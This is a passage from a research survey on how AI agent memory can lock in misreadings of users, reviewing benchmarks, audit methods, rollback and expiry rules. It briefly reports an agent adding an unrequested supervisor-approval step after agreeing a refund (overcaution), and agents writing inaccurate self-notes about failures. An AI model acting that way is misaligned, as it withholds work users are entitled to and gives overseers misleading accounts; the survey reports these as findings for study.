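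When the agent's memory retrieved past episodes by meaning, the retrieved text included the latest value in 55 hard-tier episodes. The agent acted on that value in 30 and ignored it in 25, or 45 percent. The true share ignored may be somewhat lower, because the automatic check missed some values that the agent had reformatted. The retrieved text often contained both the old and new values, with nothing to show which was current.

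When a user states a change this plainly, a self-written summary can handle it well. On the hard tier, agents with a summary that a model rewrote after every episode succeeded on 70 to 100 percent of memory-dependent tasks, depending on the domain, compared with 35 to 70 percent for agents that used retrieval. This is good evidence that summaries don't always preserve outdated information. It is weaker evidence about how they handle a misreading such as "prefers brief answers", which the user may never explicitly correct.

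Mishra and Mishra also put deliberately outdated records into the customer-support memories. At a rate of 30 percent, success fell by 25 percentage points for a hybrid of stored facts and retrieval, the only drop that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Success fell by 20 points for a store of model-extracted facts, but by at most 5 for an earlier version with hand-written extraction rules, because the rules rejected corrupted records that the model accepted. These figures measure immediate harm, whereas a lock-in test would keep the planted records in place and follow them through later updates.

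Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75 percent of the time even with complete transcripts, because it would quote the agreed refund and then ask for a supervisor's approval. Without this full-log baseline, its caution would have looked like a memory failure.

Feng and colleagues found a similar gap for user preferences. They tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences, asking each system to recall a preference and, in a separate session, to handle a request where it mattered. Even the best systems acted on only about two thirds of the preferences they could recall. Extraction helped GPT-4o-mini, which acted on about 16 percent of the preferences it could recall from the full history, but 55 percent with Mem0. The gap matters for lock-in because both stored misreadings and stored corrections may have no effect on an agent's answers.

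Testing only the behaviour can also mislead. In one experiment in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, a simulated user asked the agent to correct or delete a saved note. After two such requests, later answers relied on the claim slightly less often than when the agent had saved nothing, yet about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. A tester would have needed to check both the answers and the notes to avoid concluding either that the error was gone or that the correction had failed. The remaining notes might resurface in a later session, or they might never affect an answer again.

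| Stored line | Answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Brief | The misreading is active |
| Present | Detailed | The misreading is dormant and could return |
| Gone | Brief | Another entry, recent chat or the model's default is responsible |
| Gone | Detailed | The agent has recovered or forgotten, which the truly brief user helps to tell apart |

A misreading can persist in different words, so searching the memory for the exact phrase can miss it. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to read the memory and state what it reveals about the user. The model does this once with everything stored and once with only the five entries that the system's own search returns, which distinguishes what the system has stored from what it can retrieve. In the paper's tests, agents completed nearly all tasks even without memory, while the model's reconstructions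 of the users' hidden traits scored only about 0.6 out of 1. Performance on ordinary tasks therefore reveals little about the quality of a memory, and a lock-in test needs questions whose right answer depends on the user's preference.

### What existing benchmarks measure

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions, with the evidence for each hidden in a long chat history. They test whether a system can recall details, combine information across sessions, reason about dates, use updated information, and admit when the history contains no answer. The surrounding sessions conflict with the evidence as little as possible, and each question is asked once, at the end. As *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out, every answer is a fact that someone explicitly stated in the conversation, so a system that also stored a wrong guess about the user, such as "prefers brief answers", would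 rarely lose points for it.

The questions about updates come closest to testing lock-in, but the old information in them was once true. This is also the case in PersonaMem, which Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me*. It follows 20 invented people whose tastes change over up to 60 sessions. The model picks the best of four replies, and because some wrong replies fit an earlier taste, the benchmark can catch a model that keeps using old preferences. When the right reply depended on the latest preference, 15 models chose it 43 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The models read the whole history in this test, so summaries did not cause the errors. The result is further evidence that the full-log baseline may fail. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) adds preferences that users reveal without stating them, which is closer to the hurried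 user's case.

A good score on either benchmark shows that an agent can remember and update what users tell it. Neither benchmark measures the agent's own false conclusions or how long they last.

*MemTrace* (2026) provides part of the missing test. It tracks individual facts about a user across sessions and finds that most errors persist even when the system can access the relevant evidence.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* comes closest to testing for lock-in, since its agents write their own notes and a new chat then tests the effect. In 38.8 percent of runs, the note gave the user's claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a stable preference. Newer models failed much less often. In one of the two agent frameworks, the failure rate fell from 71 percent with GPT-5.5 to 15 percent with GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models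 from four developers, the rate was still 41 percent when the agent had saved the claim and 17 percent when it hadn't. The main test has only one follow-up chat, so it can't measure how long a claim persists.

### What a fixed transcript misses

Many memory benchmarks feed the system a finished conversation, including another assistant's replies. Suppose the transcript has the hurried user say "Thanks, that was thorough" after a long explanation. The agent under test would have sent two sentences instead. A real user might then have asked for more, which would be evidence against the misreading, or just said "thanks", which the agent might take as confirmation. The transcript contains neither reaction, so it can make lock-in look more or less likely than it is.

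In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether a memory system holds its own conversations. They scored each system once after conversations it had held itself and once after conversations GPT-4.1 had held, and the rankings of several systems changed. The best system scored 0.291 after its own conversations and 0.253 after GPT-4.1's, and fell three ranks. A design that kept running notes in the model's input, much like a profile, went from 0.172 to 0.199. Most of the differences were small, and with 20 invented users some of the reordering may be noise.

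It makes sense to test for lock-in with both fixed user messages and a simulated user. Fixed messages give every agent the same evidence and show whether rewriting the summary is enough to preserve the error. A simulated user adds the feedback loop by reacting to each answer. Cheng and colleagues combine the two by opening each session with a fixed message and having a model improvise the user's later messages.

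### The limits of simulated users

Models that simulate users differ from people in when they complain. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. The simulators gave more information at the start and were less likely to push back when something went wrong. GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1 percent of its turns, compared with 29 percent for people.

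These differences could bias a lock-in test in either direction. If the simulator rarely sends a bare "thanks", the agent gets fewer ambiguous signals to misread, so recovery looks easier than it is. Recovery looks harder than it is when the simulator politely accepts superficial answers, because the agent then gets too few corrections. Telling the simulator to behave more like a person may not help. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people decreased.

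An agent's measured success also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only that model, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67 to 76 percent. The paper also compared simulated users with people in the United States. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39 percent of the time with people. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 31 percent of the time with people, but part of that gap comes from how the tasks were selected, since a success rate of zero can only go up. Simulated users were also a poorer stand-in for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

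Both studies cover short customer-service tasks, and nobody knows how often real users object to an answer that is merely too thin. The tester should therefore set that rate explicitly. For example, the simulated user could ask for more after half of the thin answers in one run and after a tenth in another. If the misreading survives only at the lower rate, lock-in depends on how often the product's users object.

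Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions. In tests for lock-in, those people should bring their own questions, because someone who is only playing the hurried user has no database to fix and loses nothing when the explanation is missing.

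## Auditing the summary against the record

A test with invented users shows how often a memory system locks in misreadings, but not which lines in a real user's summary are wrong. Finding those requires comparing the summary with the raw log. This audit can show that a line goes beyond what the user said and did, but it can't prove that a well-supported line is true, because people sometimes describe themselves wrongly.

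### What each entry needs

An auditor who finds only the words "prefers brief answers" has to search the whole log for whatever led to them. *HabitusMem* makes this easier by writing every entry in four parts: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope (where it applies) and its status (active, superseded or retracted). In this format, the hurried user's entry might read:

*Prefers brief answers | evidence: messages 412, 420, 431 | scope: always | status: active*

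The message numbers let the auditor look up the source, but not every entry in this format has them. In some of the training examples for *HabitusMem*'s model, the evidence is just "user statement" and the scope is "always". *HabitusMem* also checked only the format of the training entries, not their facts, so an entry can have all four fields filled in and still be wrong.

Each message in the log needs a number, a date and a speaker. When consolidation merges two entries, the new one should link to the original messages, not just to the entries it replaced. *Eywa* (2026), another memory design, separates evidence from beliefs. The system may revise or delete a belief, but it may not silently change the conversation the belief is based on.

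### Auditing one line

Suppose the hurried user's deadline fell on Friday 15 May.

1. *List the claims.* Her entry makes two claims: that she likes brief answers, and that she likes them in every situation.
2. *Find the source passages.* The auditor reads the three cited messages and the ones around them, then searches for others. In message 409, just before the first cited one, she mentions the deadline.
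3. *Judge whether the passages support the full meaning.* They show that she asked for one-line answers on three days of one week. They don't support "always".
4. *Look for contrary passages.* A search for "brief" or "short" would mostly return messages that fit the entry, so the auditor also searches for "why", "explain" and "more detail". Messages 38, 117 and 265, from earlier months, ask for reasons. In message 512, from June, she writes "explain this properly".
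5. *Decide what to do with the entry.*

| Decision | When it fits | The hurried user's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The log supports the whole claim | No change |
| Narrow | The log supports a weaker claim | Asked for one-line answers, evidence: messages 412, 420, 431, scope: 11–15 May, status: superseded |
| Mark as inferred | The claim is a reasonable guess | May want one-line answers near a deadline, evidence: inferred from one week, scope: days before a deadline, status: active |
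| Remove | The log supports no useful version | Deleted |

Narrowing fits her case, and the auditor could also add the inferred entry, but shouldn't write "because of a deadline" unless she gave that reason. If she mentioned the deadline in one message and asked for short answers in others, the auditor can tell from the log only that both happened in the same week.

Message 512 helps show whether the entry should still be there, but not whether it was justified when the system stored it, because the message arrived later. A builder who separates these two questions can tell what to repair. An entry that was never justified points to a fault in extraction or consolidation, while one that later evidence has made outdated points to a fault in updating.

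The answering model also has to follow the auditor's decision. *HabitusMem* tested this with ten short histories in which the user withdrew a preference. The entries recorded the withdrawal every time, but one answering model chose the right reply only once out of ten and the other only twice. When the user had replaced a preference with a new one, they were right nine times out of ten. Leaving a withdrawn claim out of the model's input is therefore safer than including it labeled as withdrawn.

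### When an entry cites the wrong passages

Liu and Zhao, whose counts of drifting dates and plans are cited above, built an audit method called DerivAudit. They applied it to 400 memories that models had written from two sets of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem.

They judged each memory twice. The first judgement used only the passages that the writing model had cited. The second also used as many as 12 passages that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation, for a maximum of 16 in total. The passages appeared in date order, with nothing to show which ones the writing model had cited.

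| | LoCoMo | HaluMem |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages alone were insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those memories that the wider search rescued | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Still unsupported, as a share of all memories | about 17% | about 21% |

About three fifths of the memories that looked unsupported were sound but badly cited, so an auditor who deleted every memory with insufficient citations would lose more good memories than bad ones.

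Citations can also make an inaccurate memory look accurate. One memory said that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months, and its cited passages seemed to support this. In the wider history, he was learning the violin, but the four months referred to the piano.

Liu and Zhao didn't count earlier memories as independent evidence. If the May summary says "prefers brief answers" and the June summary says "consistently prefers brief answers", an auditor who uses the May line to support the June line counts the same few messages twice. The agent's own remarks create a similar problem. "I'll keep this short, as you prefer" is in the raw log, but the agent wrote it because of the summary. An auditor can recognise such remarks more reliably if the log records which memories were in the model's context when it answered.

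A keyword search can miss relevant passages, so a failed search doesn't prove that the evidence is missing. Liu and Zhao classed a memory as unresolved when the search had reached its limit and the evidence was still insufficient. Builders need the same category, particularly for entries whose source conversations the user has deleted.

### How often model auditors are wrong

Liu and Zhao also tested whether models could make these decisions by themselves, before a memory entered the store. Of 391 memories with a settled verdict, 313 were supported and 78 were not. The table shows how many of the 78 each model wrongly accepted.

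| Model | Cited passages only | Wider history | Wider history and a list of the memory's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85% | 81% | 77% |
| Gemma | 67% | 77% | 59% |
| Llama | 83% | 90% | 88% |

Giving the models more history helped them keep sound memories that had poor citations, but it also made Gemma and Llama accept more unsupported memories. A further experiment, which tested Qwen on memories that combined true facts into a false statement, suggests why. Qwen accepted 65 to 88 percent of these memories when it could see passages about the separate facts, and at most 10 percent when irrelevant text of the same length replaced those passages. Related passages seem to make a claim more convincing even when they don't establish it.

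Gemma did best at rejecting unsupported memories, but its results show the risk of deleting whatever a model flags. Given the wider history and the list of claims, it rejected about 51 of the 391 memories, of which about 32 were unsupported and 19 were sound. It missed another 46 unsupported memories, so deleting the ones it rejected would lower the unsupported share of the store only from 20 percent to about 14.

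A longer list of claims to check can make the model reject more sound memories. When Liu and Zhao added four true but unrelated claims to the list, Gemma's acceptance of sound memories fell from 93 to 3 percent, and Llama's fell from 97 to 36 percent. The auditor should split a summary line into the claims it contains and add no others.

Contrary passages were much more useful. When the evidence included an explicit correction that applied to the memory, Qwen wrongly accepted the memory at most 1.4 percent of the time. Searching for corrections is therefore probably more useful than collecting further support, at least for facts that users correct outright. A request like "Explain this properly" is less explicit, so a model could still treat it as an exception.

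All three are open models with between 30 and 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do considerably better. The reference verdicts also came from models, but by a slower method. Two models assessed each claim separately, and a third settled their disagreements without being shown which model had given which answer. They answered whether the claim was clear enough to judge, whether any passages established it, and whether any contradicted it, instead of choosing a verdict. Human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of the verdicts in a sample, which is encouraging for builders who can run several model calls per entry.

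### Why audits and rollbacks fail together

Audits get little attention in research on agent memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and recorded which stages of memory handling each one addressed. Of these, 269 covered retrieval, 88 covered auditing, and only 27 covered rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad entry. None reported how well recovery from a corrupted memory worked or what resources it required.

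These counts cover research papers, so they don't measure how many products keep audit records. Because Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on topics such as rollback and deletion, auditing and rollback may be even rarer in the literature as a whole.

Audits and rollbacks rely on links the system has to save while it is working. Suppose a builder discovers that the entry "prefers brief answers" is wrong. To audit the entry, they need the messages behind it, and to roll it back, they need to know which later entries and actions depended on it. If the system saved neither kind of link, the builder can restore a summary from before the entry was written, but this also throws out everything the agent has correctly learned since.

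Some effects are also harder to undo than a change to the text. If an agent has stored "prefers video calls" and sent the user's editor an invitation, restoring the old text is easy but won't withdraw the invitation. Ding and colleagues consider rollback of such outside effects the rarest kind.

The two kinds of link have different uses. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents record their work, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. A log might show that the agent read "prefers brief answers" before sending two sentences about database indexes. This explains the short answer, but it isn't evidence that the user prefers brief answers. To check that, the builder needs the links back to the user's messages, which the ledger in Chen and colleagues' Grounding Layer keeps for standing arrangements.

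### A design that permits review

In May 2026, Anthropic launched a process called dreaming for Managed Agents, its service for developers who run agents on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream reads an existing memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, adds new insights, and writes the result to a separate store.

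The original store is unchanged. A developer can inspect the new one, then switch the agent to it or discard it. The system keeps a transcript of the dream, so a reviewer can see what the model read and wrote. Review is optional, however, because the system can also update memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

Unlike a model that rewrites only from its old summary, a dream can read the original conversations. But the result depends on which sessions the developer selects. If a dream reads only the sessions from the deadline week, it has no evidence that the hurried user normally likes explanations. Keeping the latest value works well for an address, but on that Friday it would have set her preferred answer length to "one line".

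According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory in the store adds a new version, and the developer can restore an old one by writing its text back. The system may delete versions after 30 days, although it always keeps recent ones. An error introduced in May could be hard to trace in September unless the developer had exported the history. The guide suggests archiving or deleting the original store after switching to a dream's output. Deleting the store also deletes its version history, so archiving is better if someone may need to audit it later.

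Each version records the kind of change and who made it. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* explains that when an agent made the change, the record names the agent's session. This narrows the search, but a session can contain hundreds of messages, and the auditor still has to find the ones that support the claim. If a dream wrote the line, the record may name only the dream's own session.

### What a comparison of two versions hides

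Reviewing a dream by comparing the old store with the new one and reading only what changed catches new errors but misses older ones. A misreading that has locked in, such as a mistaken "prefers brief answers", will normally be in both versions, so the comparison won't show it.

Comparing two versions of the summary also can't reveal evidence that both omit. The hurried user's months of requests for explanations may exist only in the log, and two summaries that leave them out will look consistent.

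Some harmful changes appear in the comparison but look like good editing. If "asks for one-line answers when working to a deadline" becomes "prefers brief answers", the new line is shorter and easier to read, but it drops the condition about deadlines. The user's entry reached that wording in two steps, and a reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one might have approved both. The reviewer should compare a changed line with its source messages, or at least with its first version.

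Deletions have the same problem. If the new version drops "likes worked examples", the reviewer can't tell from the two stores whether the model removed a mistaken entry or the only evidence against another mistaken entry.

Checking each line of the summary against the log doesn't reveal what the summary leaves out. To find omissions, the auditor has to choose passages from the log and check whether the summary reflects what matters in them. Ma and colleagues do this with simulated users whose traits they know. When a trait is missing from the memory, a model reads the conversation to see whether the user ever revealed it. They count the gap as a memory failure only if the user did. Otherwise, they look for the cause in the task, the assistant or the simulated user.

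### Who should do the audit

The easiest auditor to use is the model that wrote the summary, but it is also the most likely to repeat the mistake, because whatever made "prefers brief answers" seem reasonable in May could do so again in June. The models tested in MirageBench were also unreliable at judging their own over-inference.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) provides similar evidence from agents that write down why they failed a task and read their notes before the next attempt. In 16 household tasks where the agents were stuck, none of their 121 notes named the correct object, even though the environment gave them the correct task again before each attempt. The researchers chose these tasks because the agents kept repeating themselves, so this isn't a general error rate. When ordinary code extracted the signs of failure from the record instead, 86 percent of the notes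 named the correct object. The agents still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, so more accurate notes weren't enough by themselves.

If the same model has to do the audit, it should work in a new session that includes the claim and the passages but not its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's Managed Agents takes a similar approach to task results, using a separate grader with its own context window.

A second model may catch mistakes that the first misses, but it helps less if their mistakes overlap. Gemma accepted 59 percent of unsupported memories in its best setting and Qwen 77 percent. If their errors were independent, about 45 percent would get past both. If Qwen accepted everything that Gemma did, 59 percent still would. Letting either model reject an entry also means losing the sound memories that each wrongly rejects.

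Disagreement between models is still useful, because it shows a person where to look. In one of *HabitusMem*'s tests, ten accurate memories recorded that the user had bought something as a birthday gift for her sister. One model judged one of the ten correct, while another judged nine correct. The fault lay in the instructions, which told the models to reject a memory that presented the item as the user's own interest, even though the user had said earlier that she liked it too.

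A person can notice a bad instruction like this, and can recognise that a polite "thanks" is little evidence about answer length. But at three minutes per entry, a person would need 100 hours to check 2,000 entries, the limit in Anthropic's system. Model checks are much cheaper. One of Liu and Zhao's simple checks used about 400 tokens, so 2,000 of them would cost roughly 22 cents at the GPT-5-mini price for full histories in the Mem0 test. Even with ten times as much text per entry, the checks would cost only a few dollars.

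Privacy is a bigger obstacle to human review. A reviewer who checks a line about a user's health may have to read what the user told the agent in confidence. The builder can limit this by having a model find the relevant passages and showing the reviewer only those, without the user's name. But if the model misses passages that contradict the summary, the reviewer won't see them either, so it is worth asking some users for permission to review their full logs.

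It is reasonable to have one model check every entry, a different model recheck the doubtful ones, and a person review the disagreements and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because two models that make the same mistake will agree.

### Sampling a large store

Suppose an agent's store holds 2,000 entries and a person has time to audit 260. A purely random sample would include few of the entries that could do the most harm, so it makes sense to divide the store into groups before sampling. The error counts below are invented.

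| Group | Entries | Audited | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, money and standing permissions | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Changed in the latest consolidation | 220 | 60 | 24 |
| Unchanged and often retrieved | 300 | 60 | 15 |
| Unchanged and rarely retrieved | 1,400 | 60 | 6 |

The auditor checks every item in the first group, because a single error there could be serious, and a random sample from each of the other groups. The second group covers new damage from rewriting the summary. A locked-in misreading would do the most harm in the third group, and comparing versions of the summary would not reveal it.

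The auditor found 53 unsupported entries among 260, or 20 percent, but this overstates the rate for the store because the sample contains too many entries from the riskier groups. To correct for this, we apply each group's error rate to all of its entries:

*(0.10 × 80 + 0.40 × 220 + 0.25 × 300 + 0.10 × 1,400) / 2,000 ≈ 15.6 percent.*

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 21 percent. Because 40 percent of the sampled entries that had recently changed were unsupported, the builder should audit the rest of that group and find out what went wrong in the consolidation. The often-retrieved group probably needs a full audit too, since 25 percent of its sampled entries were unsupported.

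Entries from the same conversation often share an error, so 60 entries from three conversations are much less informative than 60 entries that each come from a different conversation. Liu and Zhao gave each conversation equal weight in their main estimates for a similar reason. If the store covers many users, the auditor should first choose users at random and then choose entries from each.

Auditors need a larger sample to find rare errors. In one part of Liu and Zhao's audit, claims that the log directly contradicted made up about 0.6 percent of the final labels. They had planned for a pilot of 102 judgements to include at least one such contradiction, but later calculated that a sound method would have found none about half the time. At that rate, an auditor would need to check about 475 claims for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

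The builder should also measure how many errors the auditor misses, for example by adding 50 realistic false entries to a copy of the store and counting how many the auditor finds. If it finds only 20, a clean report on the real store is weak evidence that the store is accurate. Some of the false entries should resemble "prefers brief answers" and have real messages that seem to support them, because a test with only obvious errors would overstate how many real errors the auditor catches.

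## Setting rules for updating and expiry

Between audits, the memory system follows rules its builder wrote in advance for when to change an entry, stop using it or check it again. No single rule suits every entry, because entries go wrong in different ways.

### What a time limit can catch

Suppose the hurried user's summary contains four entries that are wrong by the end of June.

| Entry | What went wrong | What a 30-day limit would do |
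|---|---|---|
| "Lives in Leeds" | Explicit change: she wrote "I moved to York" | Remove the entry, but up to 30 days later than necessary |
| "Cycles to work" | Implied change: she mentioned buying a desk because her office has closed | Remove the entry even if the model missed the hint |
| "Is preparing a release for 15 May" | Finished goal: the date has passed | Remove the entry, though a limit set to the date itself would be better |
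| "Prefers brief answers" | It was never true | Remove the entry, unless something renews it or extraction writes it again |

A time limit works best for a goal that will be finished by a set date, because the end date is already known when the system stores the entry. It is only a backup for changes the user states plainly, which the self-written summaries in Mishra and Mishra's tests already handled fairly well.

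If a claim was never true, a time limit only restricts how long it can do harm. "Prefers brief answers" was wrong from the first day, so its age doesn't reveal the error. If the user has another deadline in July, the system may also extract the same claim again and store it with a new date. The limit deletes true entries too, so she would have to repeat her job and her sister's name every month.

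### Changes the user only implies

Implied changes are the hardest to write a rule for, because the system has to notice them first. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that a memory from an earlier one is outdated. They hid both remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation.

In some scenarios, the two remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, so a cycling route is no longer good advice, although the user never mentions cycling again.

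Each scenario comes with three questions, for 1,200 in total:

- *Recognising* the change: does the user still commute by bike?
- *Resisting* a false premise: the question takes the daily bike ride for granted and asks for a maintenance plan.
- *Acting* on the change: the user asks for a commute plan for the week, with no hint that anything is different.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems.

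| System | Overall | Same attribute: recognise | Resist | Act | Knock-on: recognise | Resist | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full log | 55.2 | 92.0 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, full log | 31.3 | 76.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 3.5 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4, full log | 15.7 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 1.0 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
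| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 22.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 6.5 |

Qwen3.5-27B identified 76 percent of the same-attribute changes when asked directly, but acted on only 39 percent. A builder who tests an agent by asking "Where does the user live now?" would therefore overestimate how well it uses the answer. Models did worst when the question assumed the outdated fact. Users who have changed a routine may still ask such questions out of habit.

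Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5.4 had the full log rather than a summary and still missed many changes, so most of these failures aren't lock-in. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better. The memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model that scored 8.7 percent when given the log itself, so their scores are weak evidence of how memory would compare with the log in a stronger assistant.

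LightMem's results show that a memory system can find an old entry and still fail to update it. The new evidence was among the 20 entries LightMem retrieved for 68 to 78 percent of the questions, depending on the kind of question. When that evidence first arrived, LightMem's search for related entries found the old one 60.5 percent of the time, but the system judged only 3.3 percent of those old entries to need an update. Both the old and new entries then stayed in memory, and the answering model had to choose between them.

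Chao and colleagues' proposed fix, CUPMEM, makes that choice when the new evidence arrives. A model reviews the old entries that the change could affect, including those about other parts of the user's life, and keeps each one, replaces it, archives it as stale or marks the current state as unknown. When it answers, the model can treat only active entries as current. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent.

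Most of the gain came from recognising changes and resisting false premises. CUPMEM acted correctly on 32 percent of the same-attribute changes and 43 percent of the knock-on changes, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did when given the raw log. Retiring the old entry stops the agent from relying on it, but the agent still has to work out how to act in the new situation.

Tuning a system on this benchmark could also make it too quick to retire memories. Every scenario contains a real change, so the scores don't penalise a system for retiring memories that are still true. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives there. But the user might be on holiday, so changing the home address on this evidence would also be an over-inference. Marking it "unknown"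 would be safer. Similarly, a user's broken leg will heal, so the system should suspend "cycles to work" rather than delete it.

### Why the old version has to leave the model's input

Some systems keep both versions and rely on the model to pick the newer one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They gave the model invented facts in numbered statements and told it that a higher number replaces a lower one. If one statement said Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one said Thomas Kyd did, the right answer was Kyd.

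For 74 such questions, each model received the latest fact and three unrelated statements. When the obsolete fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell from 100 to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the obsolete answer.

Raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy across 100 questions from 45 to 32 percent, even though the latest fact was always present.

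Both models are small, and the stronger one lost far less. The obsolete facts also often matched what the models had learned in training, as with Beaumarchais, so the models may have given those answers because they were familiar rather than because they were older. A model has no knowledge from training of where a particular user lives, but it may well treat brief answers as a likely preference for anyone, which would favour the misreading of the hurried user.

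*Fortunate Recall* reports a similar pattern for facts about invented users. Its system passed 75.8 percent of questions when the retrieved facts were all current and 6.0 percent when they included outdated ones. The outdated facts may not explain the whole gap, because those questions may have been harder anyway. Agents that use tools also have to choose between memory and current information. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests this choice with cases such as a meeting that is in Room A according to memory but in Room B according to a current, authoritative source.

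An outdated entry should go to an archive that the model doesn't normally see, because deleting it would prevent the agent from answering questions like "Where did I live last year?"

### Claims that depend on a replaced claim

When a user moves from Leeds to York, the system needs to check other entries that may depend on the old address as well as "lives in Leeds". It may also have stored "takes the train from Leeds station" and a plan to book the 7:40 every Monday. A rule that compares statements one pair at a time could miss these entries because they may not appear to contradict "I moved to York".

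Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store memories as a graph, with links for "this supports that" and "that was used for this". When new evidence arrives, a model identifies the entry it replaces, and fixed rules then follow the links:

1. "Lives in Leeds" becomes *superseded*.
2. "Takes the train from Leeds station", which it supported, becomes *needs verification*. The agent can still use it, but ranks it lower.
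3. The Monday booking, which used the train entry, becomes *historical only*.
4. "Likes the art gallery in Leeds" stays *active*, because nothing links it to her address, even though it also mentions Leeds.

The system keeps the text of all four entries. Before the model answers, a separate check looks for outdated assumptions in the question. If it finds one, it gives the model both the old and the current fact.

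On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors, and the best alternative, modelled on A-Mem, made 29. All of the difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact. The separate check seems to explain most of the difference, because without the check PACMI got 50 of the 100 questions of this kind wrong instead of 3. Without the step that follows the links, total errors rose from 3 to 11, but this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the new evidence usually reached the model anyway, so the links might matter more in a large memory store.

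The main obstacle to using PACMI is that the benchmark supplies the links. Wang and colleagues say they didn't study how to extract them from ordinary memory text. In a real system, a model would have to record the links when it writes each entry or infer them later. The study measured neither missing links, which would leave the Monday booking in place, nor false ones, which would retire a good entry.

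It does provide good evidence against overwriting memories. A version that rewrote them in place found every directly replaced entry but correctly answered only 42 percent of questions about the past.

### Four rules compared

The system can remove or re-check an entry on a fixed date. GitHub (2026) launched memory for its coding assistant, Copilot, with a 28-day expiry. This kind of rule is predictable and takes little work to apply, but it doesn't account for an entry's content. The date can also trigger a rewrite, as when ChatGPT changes a planned trip to Singapore into a past one.

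With **gradual decay**, an entry loses weight over time instead of expiring all at once. *Fortunate Recall* sets a *half-life*, the time in which the weight halves, for each kind of fact: 19 days for identity, 6 for preferences and 4 for logistics such as a flight. The weight affects how high a fact ranks in a search, so an old fact can still come up if it fits the question well.

The exact half-lives mattered little in that system. For ten of the eleven categories, the search returned nearly the same facts when the researchers made the decay up to four times faster or slower. Replacing the categories with generic rules for expiry and replacement did not significantly change how often retrieval passed the test either. But the share of questions for which the answering model made up answers roughly doubled, from 12.0 to 24.2 percent, so sorting facts by kind still seems worthwhile.

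Decay can also lower the ranking of facts the agent needs. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026) found that when facts were ranked by decay weight, the share of questions for which the needed facts were reachable fell by 5.3 percentage points. They now use decay only to decide which facts move from the main store to an archive. Their system also searches the archive for every question, so an "expired" misreading could still reach the model.

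The unit used to measure a memory's age also matters. If the hurried user takes three weeks off, a six-day half-life reduces the weight of her preferences to about 9 percent, although she has done nothing to suggest that they changed. Edogun and colleagues avoid this by counting conversation turns instead of days. A memory about a flight still needs a calendar expiry date, because the flight leaves whether or not she talks to the agent.

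**Replacement by newer evidence.** The simplest version keeps only the latest value, which would have misread the hurried user during her deadline week.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, wait for contrary evidence to build up. Each entry has a key, which could be "answer length", and a value, which could be "brief". With *s* observations for the value and *f* against it, the system estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

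*(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).*

The first rule withdraws an entry if its estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Five requests for brevity during the deadline week would give "brief" an estimate of 6/7, or 0.86, and it would take 14 requests for detail to bring that below 0.3. Such a long delay would be close to lock-in, so a second rule uses only recent results. It withdraws the entry if there are at least three recent results and fewer than about a third support it.

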